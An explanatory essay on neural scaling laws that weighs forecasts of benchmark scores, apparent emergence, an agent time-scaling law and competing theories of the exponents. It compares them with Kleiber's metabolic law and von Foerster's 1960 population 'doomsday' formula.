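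Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) give the most direct reply. They found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular benchmarks, provided that every model has the same number of training tokens per parameter. Forecasting accuracy directly from the training budget worked better than forecasting loss first and then converting it, because the errors from two steps can compound. Their finding is compatible with that of Lourie and colleagues, who deliberately looked across tasks and setups. The Apple team worked under favorable conditions, with a single training recipe and a few established benchmarks.

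Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability among the wrong answers, as well as on how much it gives the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30 percent. It scores a point if each of three wrong answers gets less, but nothing if one of them gets 35 percent. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* documents this problem across five model families and twelve benchmarks. Each step in converting probabilities into a score weakened the relation with scale.

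Some researchers have stopped looking for one formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single family of curves can describe every task, and that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information. It proposes instead a neural network that forecasts scores from the losses on individual tokens. Li and Liu used TabPFN to forecast the average score on ten tasks for models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters. Its average error was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for XGBoost, but it underestimated the best of the largest models. Such tools may be useful to developers, but their successful forecasts are not evidence for a simple law.

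### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. If many abilities appeared this way, nobody could forecast them from small models, even with an accurate scaling law for loss. Researchers disagree about whether the ability itself appears suddenly or only the score jumps.

Suppose a task has 30 steps and the answer counts only if every step is right. At 90 percent accuracy per step, a model succeeds 0.9^30 of the time, or 4 percent. At 99 percent, it succeeds 74 percent of the time. Now suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error per step:

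| Compute | Error per step | Success on the whole task | −ln(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 47% | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 69% | 0.38 |

The error per step follows an exact power law, but on a test of 100 such tasks the smallest model would probably score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. The last column also roughly halves each time, so a formula like OpenAI's for HumanEval would show the apparent jump as a nearly straight line.

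Delphi's results fit this account. Below about 10^21 operations, accuracy stays near chance while the probabilities of the correct answers rise smoothly. Marin therefore forecasts those probabilities first, then converts them into accuracy with a sigmoid.

However, changing the measure does not remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which some improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". The steps of a real task also differ in difficulty, and a model may fail all of them for the same reason, so the multiplication in the example may not hold. A smooth measure can also be the wrong one for the decision at hand. Someone who wants to know when a model will complete all 30 steps has to forecast the success rate, and a small error in predicting per-step accuracy causes a large error in that forecast. If the multiplication does hold, raising per-step accuracy from 97 to 98 percent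 raises the success rate from 40 to 55 percent.

### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. One example is Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that further scaling had reversed some, but not all, of the known cases.

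Lourie and colleagues still found inverse scaling in 2025, so the pattern is real. But extrapolating a decline is no safer than extrapolating an improvement, and their models were too small to show whether scores would keep falling in much larger ones.

### What the skeptics dispute

Gary Marcus, Sara Hooker and Toby Ord are prominent skeptics of scaling, but only Marcus's argument depends on a scaling law having failed. In a 2024 essay reposted by OODA Loop, Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote that recent unreleased models were less powerful than the laws had predicted. He complained that supporters had replaced one law with three, adding one for further training after the main run and another for letting a model compute longer before it answers.

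The complaint about new laws has merit, because if supporters can switch to another curve whenever one fails, every curve they might have switched to counts as a formula tried, as with Eddington's revised derivations. But researchers can also test each new law separately. The claim that the original law had failed was weaker, because it relied on what people in the field were saying about models that outsiders could not examine. Delphi's later forecast is direct evidence that loss can still follow the curve, though at a smaller scale than the models Marcus had in mind.

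Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that the relation between compute and performance is unstable, since newer small models often beat older large ones. Hooker also argues that scaling laws have predicted only loss well. Lourie's results support the second claim, but the evidence on the first is mixed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 records of model performance to estimate the highest scores that models reach with a given amount of training compute. These highest scores were mostly stable over time, except in mathematics, where they kept rising. Typical models could still improve a great deal while the highest scores for their compute stayed the same.

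Ord, a philosopher, accepts the laws but objects that they imply a very poor rate of return on compute. Under Kaplan's compute law, which has no floor, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The refitted Chinchilla law has a floor, and its exponents imply that halving the excess loss, the part above the floor, takes about 49 times as much compute. At 10^23 operations, that excess is about 0.21 nats. Halving it twice, to 0.05, would take about 2,400 times as much compute, and the second halving would remove only half as much loss as the first. Ord's conclusion is less dramatic under this better formula, but still right about the direction.

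Defenders of scaling laws reply that the laws predict loss, not usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes technical measures from value to users. Its example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though the model's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. On this view, a disappointing product doesn't refute the law, but the law alone can't justify the cost of a larger model either. Loss is a poor guide to value because, as the 30-step example shows, a small improvement per step can make a task possible or make no practical difference.

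### ByteDance's law for agents

In July 2026 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, proposed a law for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions and responding to the results. It relates an agent's score to the time spent on a task, with no change to the model's size or training. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the formula is

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

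S(t) is the agent's best score up to time t, averaged over many tasks. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β controls how steeply the score rises. The curve is a sigmoid when time is on a logarithmic scale. Late in a run, the gap to the ceiling shrinks approximately as a power law with exponent β.

The researchers ran each of five models three times on each of 134 tasks, including software engineering, scientific problems and mathematical proofs, for 12 hours per run. The formula explained at least 99.7 percent of the variation in each model's average score. It also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, both with fewer models.

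The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, partly because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the long plateaus and jumps in individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.390 for ByteDance's formula. These differences are too small to establish which curve is right.

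ByteDance fitted the first 6.5 hours of each average curve and forecast the rest, up to hour 12, with a typical error below one point for every model. But the forecast covered less time than the fit, and the models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. A straight line through each model's published scores at 4 and 6 hours, with time on a logarithmic scale, misses the 12-hour scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points. A harder test would be to fit the first 12 hours of the 72-hour runs and forecast the remaining 60.

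The experiment gives better evidence that the agents learn as they work. On 17 tasks, one model scored an average of 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run. The best of six separate 2-hour attempts, with no memory carried between them, averaged 36.1. The difference can't come from having more chances to get lucky, because the total time was the same.

ByteDance also reported that learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers compared successive models released between September 2025 and April 2026 by how many points each gained in two hours on 18 tasks. Chen (2026), in *China’s ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, described this as agents doubling their own learning speed by interacting with their environments, but no agent in the experiment doubled its own speed. Like METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, the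 three-month doubling time describes a trend over calendar time, and the formula for S(t) does not predict it.

ByteDance also derives the curve, by treating a task as a network of small achievements in which each one makes others easier to reach. Progress is then fastest when about half are complete, which produces a sigmoid. But the logarithmic time scale comes from a further assumption about the structure of these networks, and β still has to be fitted.

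## Check whether a mechanism yields the exponent

An accurate forecast is evidence that a scaling law holds, but it doesn't explain why. For that, researchers need a mechanism, an account of how learning works that implies the power law. Many proposed mechanisms can produce some power law, so the harder test is whether they yield the measured exponent. Biologists have applied that test for over a century to the relation between an animal's size and its metabolism, and their results give reason for caution.

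### Kleiber's law

A resting animal has to lose heat as fast as it produces it. In 1839 Sarrus and Rameaux proposed that metabolic rate therefore depends on surface area, which grows as body mass to the power 2/3. Max Rubner tested the idea in dogs in 1883, as *On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* recounts. By the early twentieth century many biologists claimed that the 2/3 exponent was universal, according to *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law*. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found an exponent of 3/4. An animal 100 times as heavy as another would use about 22 times as much energy if the exponent were 2/3, and about 32 times as much if it were 3/4.

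In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived 3/4 from the branching of blood vessels. In simplified form, the argument has four steps:

1. An animal's energy use is proportional to its number of capillaries, n.
2. Vessels branch without changing their total cross-section, so the cross-section of the main artery is also proportional to n.
3. The network has to fill a three-dimensional body, so its length grows as n^(1/3). The volume of blood then grows as n × n^(1/3), or n^(4/3).
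4. Blood is a fixed share of body mass, so mass grows as n^(4/3) and energy use grows as mass^(3/4).

*Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* shows that the derivation's model gives exactly 3/4 only for infinitely large animals. For animals of realistic size, the model predicts a curve on logarithmic axes, and a straight line fitted to that curve has a slope of 0.81. The measurements also follow a curve, but it bends in the opposite direction. *Dinosaur Metabolism and the Allometry of Maximum Growth Rate* reports that most recent studies find no single exponent, because the value varies between groups of animals and data sets.

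Metabolic rate rises more slowly than mass across an enormous range of sizes, so the pattern is real, but the explanations for it are less secure. Physiologists had a theory that yielded an exponent of 2/3 when many of them believed in 2/3, and one that yielded 3/4 when most of them believed in 3/4. A match with the accepted exponent was weak evidence for either theory, because theorists and experimenters both knew which value they hoped to find. A better test was to work out what the model implied for real animals, including the curvature, which nobody had used to build it.

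### Exponents from the structure of data

Most theories of neural scaling attribute the power law to the training data. *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) assumes that a network places its data on a manifold, a smooth surface that may have many dimensions, and that the right answer changes gradually across it.

Suppose the manifold has d dimensions and a network with N parameters can divide it into about N small regions. Each region then has a width s of about N^(−1/d). If the network's output were constant within each region, its error would be proportional to s and its squared error to s², or N^(−2/d). If it instead fits a sloping plane in each region, the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴, which gives a parameter exponent of 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan expect the same exponent for cross-entropy.

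The theory's advantage is that d can be measured separately. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the distances between neighboring data points inside a trained network. To vary d, they trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks, and the parameter exponents followed 4/d. They also tested image classifiers and language models, but for language models the estimates of d were so uncertain that they could give only a lower bound.

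The prediction for language also depends on which exponent the theory should match. Kaplan's 0.076 implies a manifold with about 53 dimensions, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies 11 or 12. The exponents differ mainly because only the Chinchilla fit includes a floor on the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues object more fundamentally that text consists of discrete tokens, with no obvious manifold to divide up.

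Other theories rely on the relative importance of different patterns in the data. Natural images, for instance, vary a great deal in a few respects and progressively less in many others. If the variation in the i-th most important respect is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), a model that captures the N most important respects misses variation roughly proportional to N^(−a). Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved a model of this kind in 2022. Their network used random features, so it followed a power law without having to learn a useful representation of the data.

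Eric Michaud and colleagues applied similar arithmetic to skills in 2023. Suppose language requires many separate skills, and the k-th most common is useful with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). A model that has learned the N most common skills again has excess loss of about N^(−a). If learning each skill takes a fixed number of examples, a model learns about D^(1/(1+a)) skills from D training tokens, so the data exponent is a/(1+a).

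Researchers can test this version without counting skills, because the same constant a determines both exponents. A parameter exponent of 0.348 requires a data exponent of 0.258. The originally published Chinchilla value was 0.28, which looks close, but the corrected value is 0.366, about five standard errors from the predicted one. The simplest form of the skills theory therefore fitted the mistaken constants better than the corrected ones. A defender could reply that bigger networks don't acquire skills in direct proportion to their size, but that would add an adjustable constant, and the theory would no longer predict one exponent from the other.

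*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a simpler setting in which each word depends only on the one before it. The paper calculates how loss falls with the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The result depends on Zipf's law, the power law that relates a word's frequency to its rank. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two text collections. Like the skills theory, this one implies that the exponent could differ for text with a different mix of common and rare words.

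### Cagnetta's formula for the data exponent

The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues, which calculates the data exponent from two measurements of real text, goes further. Their idea is that more data lets a model make use of words further back. Four steps lead to the formula:

1. Measure how strongly tokens at a distance of n are associated, beyond what chance would produce. The strongest association fades as n^(−β). This β describes the text and is different from the β in the Chinchilla formula.
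2. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in these associations is about 1/√D. A model can detect the association at distance n only once n^(−β) exceeds the noise, so its horizon, the furthest distance it can use, grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. Measure how the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The part that more context could remove falls as n^(−γ).
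4. Put the horizon from step 2 in place of n. The excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)), so the data exponent is γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the formula gives an exponent of 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185. With ten times as much text, the horizon is 3.7 times as long and the excess loss is 35 percent lower. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the formula gives 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141.

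Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models on increasing amounts of each text and measured the slope of the loss on logarithmic axes. The ± values are standard errors, and the measured ranges are 95 percent intervals.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty exponent, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Association exponent, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
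| Measured on the first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on the first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured on the first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | no data |

The predicted and measured slopes agree well, and the two texts clearly have different slopes when the fits use the same number of points. On TinyStories the slope gets shallower as the fit includes larger datasets, and with 12 points the measured range only just overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the horizon nears the longest passage the model can read.

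Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the mechanism in more detail. The theory implies that loss curves for different amounts of preceding text should fall on top of one another after rescaling by n^γ and n^(2β). Most did. The exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β near 0.65. That value would imply a data exponent of 0.25, yet the model's overall loss was compatible with 0.185. They do not explain this discrepancy.

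The formula has no free constants, but its inputs are uncertain. Nobody can count every possible 16-token passage, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several other kinds of model gave consistent values, so γ is unlikely to reflect the peculiarities of one network. On WikiText, however, the central estimate of γ is based on three points, and the associations between tokens decay at a different rate beyond a distance of about 32.

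Another problem is that the formula describes only the loss above the floor, while the fits for γ and for the measured slopes are straight lines through the whole loss, which makes exponents look too small. Because both sides of the comparison omit the floor, their agreement still supports the idea of a growing horizon over the range tested. But 0.185 and 0.141 may not be the exponents that a Chinchilla-style fit would find for the same text.

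That range was small, with models of roughly 100 million to 600 million parameters and a horizon that reached a few tens of tokens. Current models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of 100,000 tokens or more. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon. If the model learns more slowly than the horizon grows, that slower learning sets the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues found that their own transformers learned quickly at distances of up to 12 tokens, but they expect shallow networks to learn too slowly.

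### Liu and Gore's fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, take the opposite view. They argue that current language models belong to a universality class, a set of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. On their account, changing the training text or architecture normally alters only the coefficients. Cagnetta and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They suggest that many architectures share an exponent when trained on the same text, but expect the exponent to change with the text.

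Liu and Gore's formula is

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

where τ is training time, m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible loss. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, so a step with a high learning rate counts for more. Each exponent has its own derivation.

The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. A model becomes more confident by spreading its scores further apart, which increases their scale, s. A confident model has little loss on clear cases, so most of its remaining loss comes from contexts where the top two scores, before scaling by s, differ by less than about 1/s. If these gaps are evenly spread near zero, the number of such contexts is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss. Training raises s at a rate proportional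 to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². So s³ grows in proportion to training time τ, which means that s grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

This simplified derivation doesn't depend on how often words occur, so its result could hold for many texts. It does assume that near-ties are about as common as slightly larger gaps. If the frequency of gaps instead fell to zero in proportion to their size, the same steps would give an exponent of 1/2. The full argument also requires the correct predictions to be strongly concentrated on a few tokens. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), by Liu, Gore and two colleagues, reports that language models meet this condition and that their loss follows the 1/3 law. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the result to attention, the part of a transformer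 that chooses which earlier tokens to use. Attention also relies on softmax and can add a term with the same exponent.

The width term comes from superposition. A language model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be perpendicular, and they interfere. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the interference is inversely proportional to the network's width.

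The depth term comes from averaging. Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers of a language model make similar small corrections to the same estimate. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging ℓ layers divides the squared error by ℓ, which gives a depth exponent of 1. If the layers instead traced out one smooth process, the exponent would be 3, but Liu and Gore report that the measured exponent is closer to 1.

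The familiar exponents follow from these three. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, and the formula implies that width and depth should grow in proportion. N then grows as m³, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). If the learning rate and batch size stay the same, training time is proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is also 1/3. Together, these exponents imply that the best model size grows as the square root of compute and that the excess loss falls with a compute exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, compared with the 0.178 implied by the Chinchilla refit.

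### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three existing sets of models. Most of their fits hold the exponents at the theoretical values and adjust only the coefficients, which cannot reveal whether other exponents would do better. The more useful results come from their additional fits with free exponents:

| Models | Runs or models used | Exponent | Theory | Free fit |
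|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 of 8 models | Time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 runs | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | Parameter | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The time and data exponents agree well with the theory. The Farseer parameter exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3, and the Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. Liu and Gore call these results broadly consistent with the theory. That is fair for an approximate law, but anyone who claims an exact exponent should want an explanation for the Farseer result. The Pythia evidence on width and depth is limited, as Liu and Gore acknowledge, because they fitted three constants to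 six models.

Liu and Gore also dropped the 10 Chinchilla runs with the fewest training tokens and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest losses, arguing that the formula applies only to well-trained models. They tried several cutoffs and kept the one that gave the smallest standard errors. But they calculated those errors with the formula's exponents already set to the theoretical values, so the errors shrink when the remaining runs fit that version of the formula closely. The rule therefore tends to keep runs that agree with the theory, and the fits that let the exponents vary used the same selection of runs. A fairer procedure would base the cutoff on a sign of poor training that doesn't depend on the formula, such as too few tokens per parameter.

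The Chinchilla refit is a partial check, because Besiroglu and colleagues had no reason to favor 1/3 and dropped only five runs. Both of their exponents are within two standard errors of 1/3. However, other teams' exponents vary much more widely, and a universal law has to explain that variation too. Differences in tuning, in the choice of floor and in how developers scale width and depth could account for some of it.

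Even if the exponents are universal, practical questions still depend on the coefficients. For the Chinchilla runs, Liu and Gore's fit with separate width and depth terms implies a best ratio of 36 tokens per parameter, while their fit with a single size term implies about 24. They therefore want researchers to spend more effort on coefficients, which they expect to vary with the data, the architecture and the training settings.

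### Could both be right?

Liu and Gore propose that Cagnetta's exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 differ from 1/3 because the two results describe different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, softmax has little effect, and the exponent follows the statistics of the text. Later, the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and the 1/3 law applies.

If so, the loss curve should get steeper as training continues. If the errors from the two mechanisms were added, the curve would get shallower instead. Suppose one error term has an exponent of 0.185, the other has an exponent of 1/3, and they start out equal. After a thousandfold increase in data, the second has fallen 10-fold but the first only 3.6-fold, so the shallower law dominates. The slower-falling of the two sources of error also dominates in Cagnetta's derivation. For Liu and Gore's proposal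 to work, the early mechanism has to stop contributing error altogether.

That could happen if the text's statistics change at longer distances, as they seem to in WikiText, or if γ is larger once the floor is subtracted. For the formula to give 1/3 on TinyStories, γ would have to be 0.59 instead of 0.325. The existing measurements don't settle the matter. As more data enters the fit, the slope falls from about 0.186 to 0.162 on TinyStories and rises from about 0.144 to 0.154 on WikiText.

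The two exponents may describe different quantities. Cagnetta and colleagues restricted the amount of text and tried to ensure that neither model size nor compute limited performance. Liu and Gore's law concerns training time, which increases with the amount of text only when the model keeps training on new text. They conclude that the number of steps limits training and that repeating the same text could keep lowering the loss, provided the text is good and varied enough. On Cagnetta and colleagues' account, repetition can't recover associations that are lost in the noise of a limited sample.

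### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether scaling laws require power laws in the data. They built a network of 8,192 points, each representing a token, joined by about 53,000 random links. They then produced "text" by walking from point to point along randomly chosen links. Most points have a similar number of links, so no tokens are much more common than the rest, and the association between tokens fades exponentially with distance. The data contains none of the power laws that the older theories require.

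Small transformers trained on these walks still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. As with ordinary text, a power law fitted much better than an exponential. Results were similar with a network in which a few points have very many links, which does put power laws into the data, but the fit for model size was slightly worse.

The random-walk result refutes the claim that a power law in the loss must come from a power law in the data, but it doesn't refute Cagnetta's account of real text. On a random walk, only the current point matters for the next step, so a model gains nothing from using a longer context, and all of its improvement comes from learning the transitions better. The formula γ/(2β) therefore doesn't apply. The walks don't contradict Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3 either, because their softmax argument requires predictions that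 concentrate on a few tokens, and a typical point on this network has about 13 equally likely successors.

The exponents also varied between random networks. On a smaller one with 1,000 points and 5,000 links, the parameter exponent fell to 0.67 and the data exponent to 0.68. Randomness alone therefore seems enough to produce a power law, but the exponents depend on the details of the network.

### When several mechanisms are enough

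Researchers can now derive a power law in loss in at least half a dozen ways, which could count in favor of scaling laws. Many quantities, such as heights and measurement errors, follow a bell curve because adding up many small independent effects produces one almost regardless of what the effects are. If power laws in loss arise just as readily, they should survive changes of data and architecture that would disrupt any single mechanism. That would help explain why the same form appears in language, images and particle physics.

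Because many mechanisms can produce a power law, observing one reveals little about its cause. If six mechanisms would each produce a power law, observing one supports all six equally, and a forecaster still doesn't know which conditions have to hold at the next scale. The exponents could distinguish the mechanisms, but measured exponents vary so widely that most theories can match one of them, as could some entry in a long enough list of simple fractions. Having many sufficient mechanisms makes the power-law form less likely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't do the same for any particular exponent.

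Some researchers draw the stronger conclusion that power laws are real but shallow. In the simplest models, the power law depends only on how the data's variation is spread over different directions, and correlations between pairs of quantities determine that spread. Artificial data with the same correlations but no grammar, facts or reasoning would therefore give the same curve. A model trained on this data would learn to predict it very well without acquiring any ability that people care about. On this view, a smooth fall in loss is a sign that the data always has more detail to learn, and the usefulness of language models needs another explanation.

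The random walks support much of this argument. Barkeshli and colleagues report that power laws fit the walks nearly as well as they fit language, and sometimes better. Nobody would say that a program understands anything if it only counts how often each point follows another, yet its excess loss falls as 1/D, because averages of random samples get more accurate in that way.

The argument is weaker when it treats exponents as equally shallow. Correlations between pairs of tokens supply only one of the two quantities in Cagnetta's formula. The other, γ, measures how much a whole passage reveals about the next token, which pairwise correlations can't determine. The theory also requires a network that can quickly learn structure within its horizon, which Cagnetta and colleagues say shallow networks and fixed-feature methods cannot do. Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that carefully selecting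 training examples can make error fall faster than a power law, so the usual curve partly reflects the practice of treating all examples alike.

A "shallow" law can also be reliable. The ideal gas law holds for many gases because it leaves out most of what distinguishes them. A scaling law could forecast loss reliably for the same reason, which would also make it almost no use for predicting which abilities a model will have.

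### Change the text and measure again

Cagnetta's theory and Liu and Gore's predict different effects from changing the statistics of the text. Suppose associations between tokens faded twice as fast with distance as they do in TinyStories, with γ unchanged. Cagnetta's formula would then halve the data exponent, from 0.185 to 0.092. Liu and Gore would expect the coefficients to change but the exponent to stay at 1/3.

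Researchers can't set β directly in real text, but they can generate artificial languages from hierarchical rules that let them set β and γ separately. They could also shuffle the sentences within each real document, which would keep the word frequencies and the grammar of each sentence but destroy most of the longer-range associations. On Cagnetta's account, a model trained on the shuffled text should stop gaining from a longer horizon once it can use a whole sentence.

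A fair test would need conditions that both sides accept in advance. The fits should include a floor. The experimenters should vary the amount of distinct text and the number of training steps separately, since the theories may concern different quantities. The models should train long enough to make confident predictions, or Liu and Gore could attribute an unexpected exponent to the early stage of training. That condition is legitimate because experimenters can check it before calculating any exponent, by measuring how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

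Another test is to replace softmax with a different way of turning scores into probabilities while keeping the text the same. If softmax produces the time exponent of 1/3, the exponent should change.

In the closest existing experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on text of varying complexity, and each side has some results to explain. The parameter exponent was roughly twice as large for the simplest text as for real text. These models all had the same depth and varied in size only through width, so if the width exponent were fixed, the parameter exponent should have been similar for every text. The data exponent barely changed, which is awkward for a theory in which it depends on long-range associations, because the simplest text has none. But the data exponent also stayed near 0.5, well above 1/3.

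These models had two layers and read passages of 50 tokens, so they may fall outside the regime that either theory describes. Which theory is right matters most to developers who are running short of web text and turning to computer code or text written by other models. If Liu and Gore are right, the old exponents would still apply, and a few runs on the new text would be enough to find the new coefficients. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, developers would have to measure the exponent again before they could trust a long extrapolation.

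## Judge trends over calendar time separately

Many well-known charts of AI progress have the date on the horizontal axis, whereas scaling laws use model size, data or compute. Such a chart can look just as regular, but time itself doesn't improve a model, so the trend continues only if something else keeps changing.

Karl Popper made the general point in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), an attack on the idea that history follows laws of development. In one of his examples, the explanation for a thread breaking combines a law (threads of this structure break under more than one pound) with initial conditions (this is such a thread, and somebody hung two pounds on it). If threads in a workshop broke more often every year because the loads kept getting heavier, that trend would have an explanation, but it would end when the loads stopped growing, while the law about threads would still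 hold. Popper accepted that explained trends exist, but added that "their persistence depends on the persistence of certain specific initial conditions" (quoted on the website Farnam Street).

The same distinction applies to AI. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, excess loss falls with a compute exponent of 0.178. If training compute quadruples every year, the excess loss of the largest models falls by 22 percent a year. If budgets stop growing and better chips alone increase compute by 30 percent a year, it falls by 5 percent a year. The same law therefore produces very different trends depending on how fast compute grows. A trend over calendar time can be a reproducible regularity, but it can't be stable under intervention, because nobody can intervene on the date. To test the trend by intervention, a forecaster has to restate it in terms of whatever drives it.

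### The population formula

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The equation's typical error was about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years. Its denominator reaches zero in late 2026, when the population would be infinite, and von Foerster and his two coauthors gave the date as Friday, November 13. Von Foerster didn't really believe this, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported, and used the equation to draw attention to population growth. The date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

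The formula had a proposed mechanism. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, but people can communicate and cooperate, so the three supposed that a larger human population would protect itself better and grow faster. Under the formula, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The table compares the formula's predictions with rounded modern estimates.

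| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | about 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | about 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | about 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | about 1% |

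This formula would have passed most of the checks in the earlier sections. It fitted two dozen estimates closely, so a chance match was unlikely. It also did well on new data for decades. A bibliography on Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date.

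The 1960 paper also included a kind of test on past data, which measured how close earlier predictions of doomsday could have come to the date the paper itself had fitted. With the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have come within 300 years of that date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This showed that estimates settled down as data accumulated, which they could do whether or not the population was heading for infinity.

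The paper's uncertainty of 5.5 years either side of its date assumed that the formula was right. Fitting rival curves would have raised some doubt. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

Two checks would have caught the error much sooner. One was to monitor the growth rate, since the mechanism concerns the rate. By 1987 the total population was still above the prediction, but the growth rate was already well below it. A population changes slowly, so the mechanism's failure took more than a decade to show in the total.

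The other check was possible in 1960. Few countries have ever recorded more than 55 births a year per 1,000 people, so even a population in which nobody died would grow by at most about 5.5 percent a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from late 2008 onward, so it was bound to fail by then, whatever happened to food or technology. It failed earlier because birth rates fell, so a larger population no longer meant faster growth.

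The 1960 equation closely fit nearly two thousand years of history, but one set of conditions roughly held throughout that period and then changed within a generation. Given Popper's distinction, the fit is weak support for the idea that simple "macrolaws" describe social evolution, though *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* still cites the equation in support of it.

### Growth in training compute

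An early trend reported for AI training compute was also too steep. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold in about five years. Epoch AI later assembled a larger collection of models and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. In 2024 it estimated that training compute for the largest models was growing by a factor of four to five a year.

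Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every six months multiplies it by about 1,000. Extending OpenAI's line for five years would therefore have overestimated compute by a factor of about 200.

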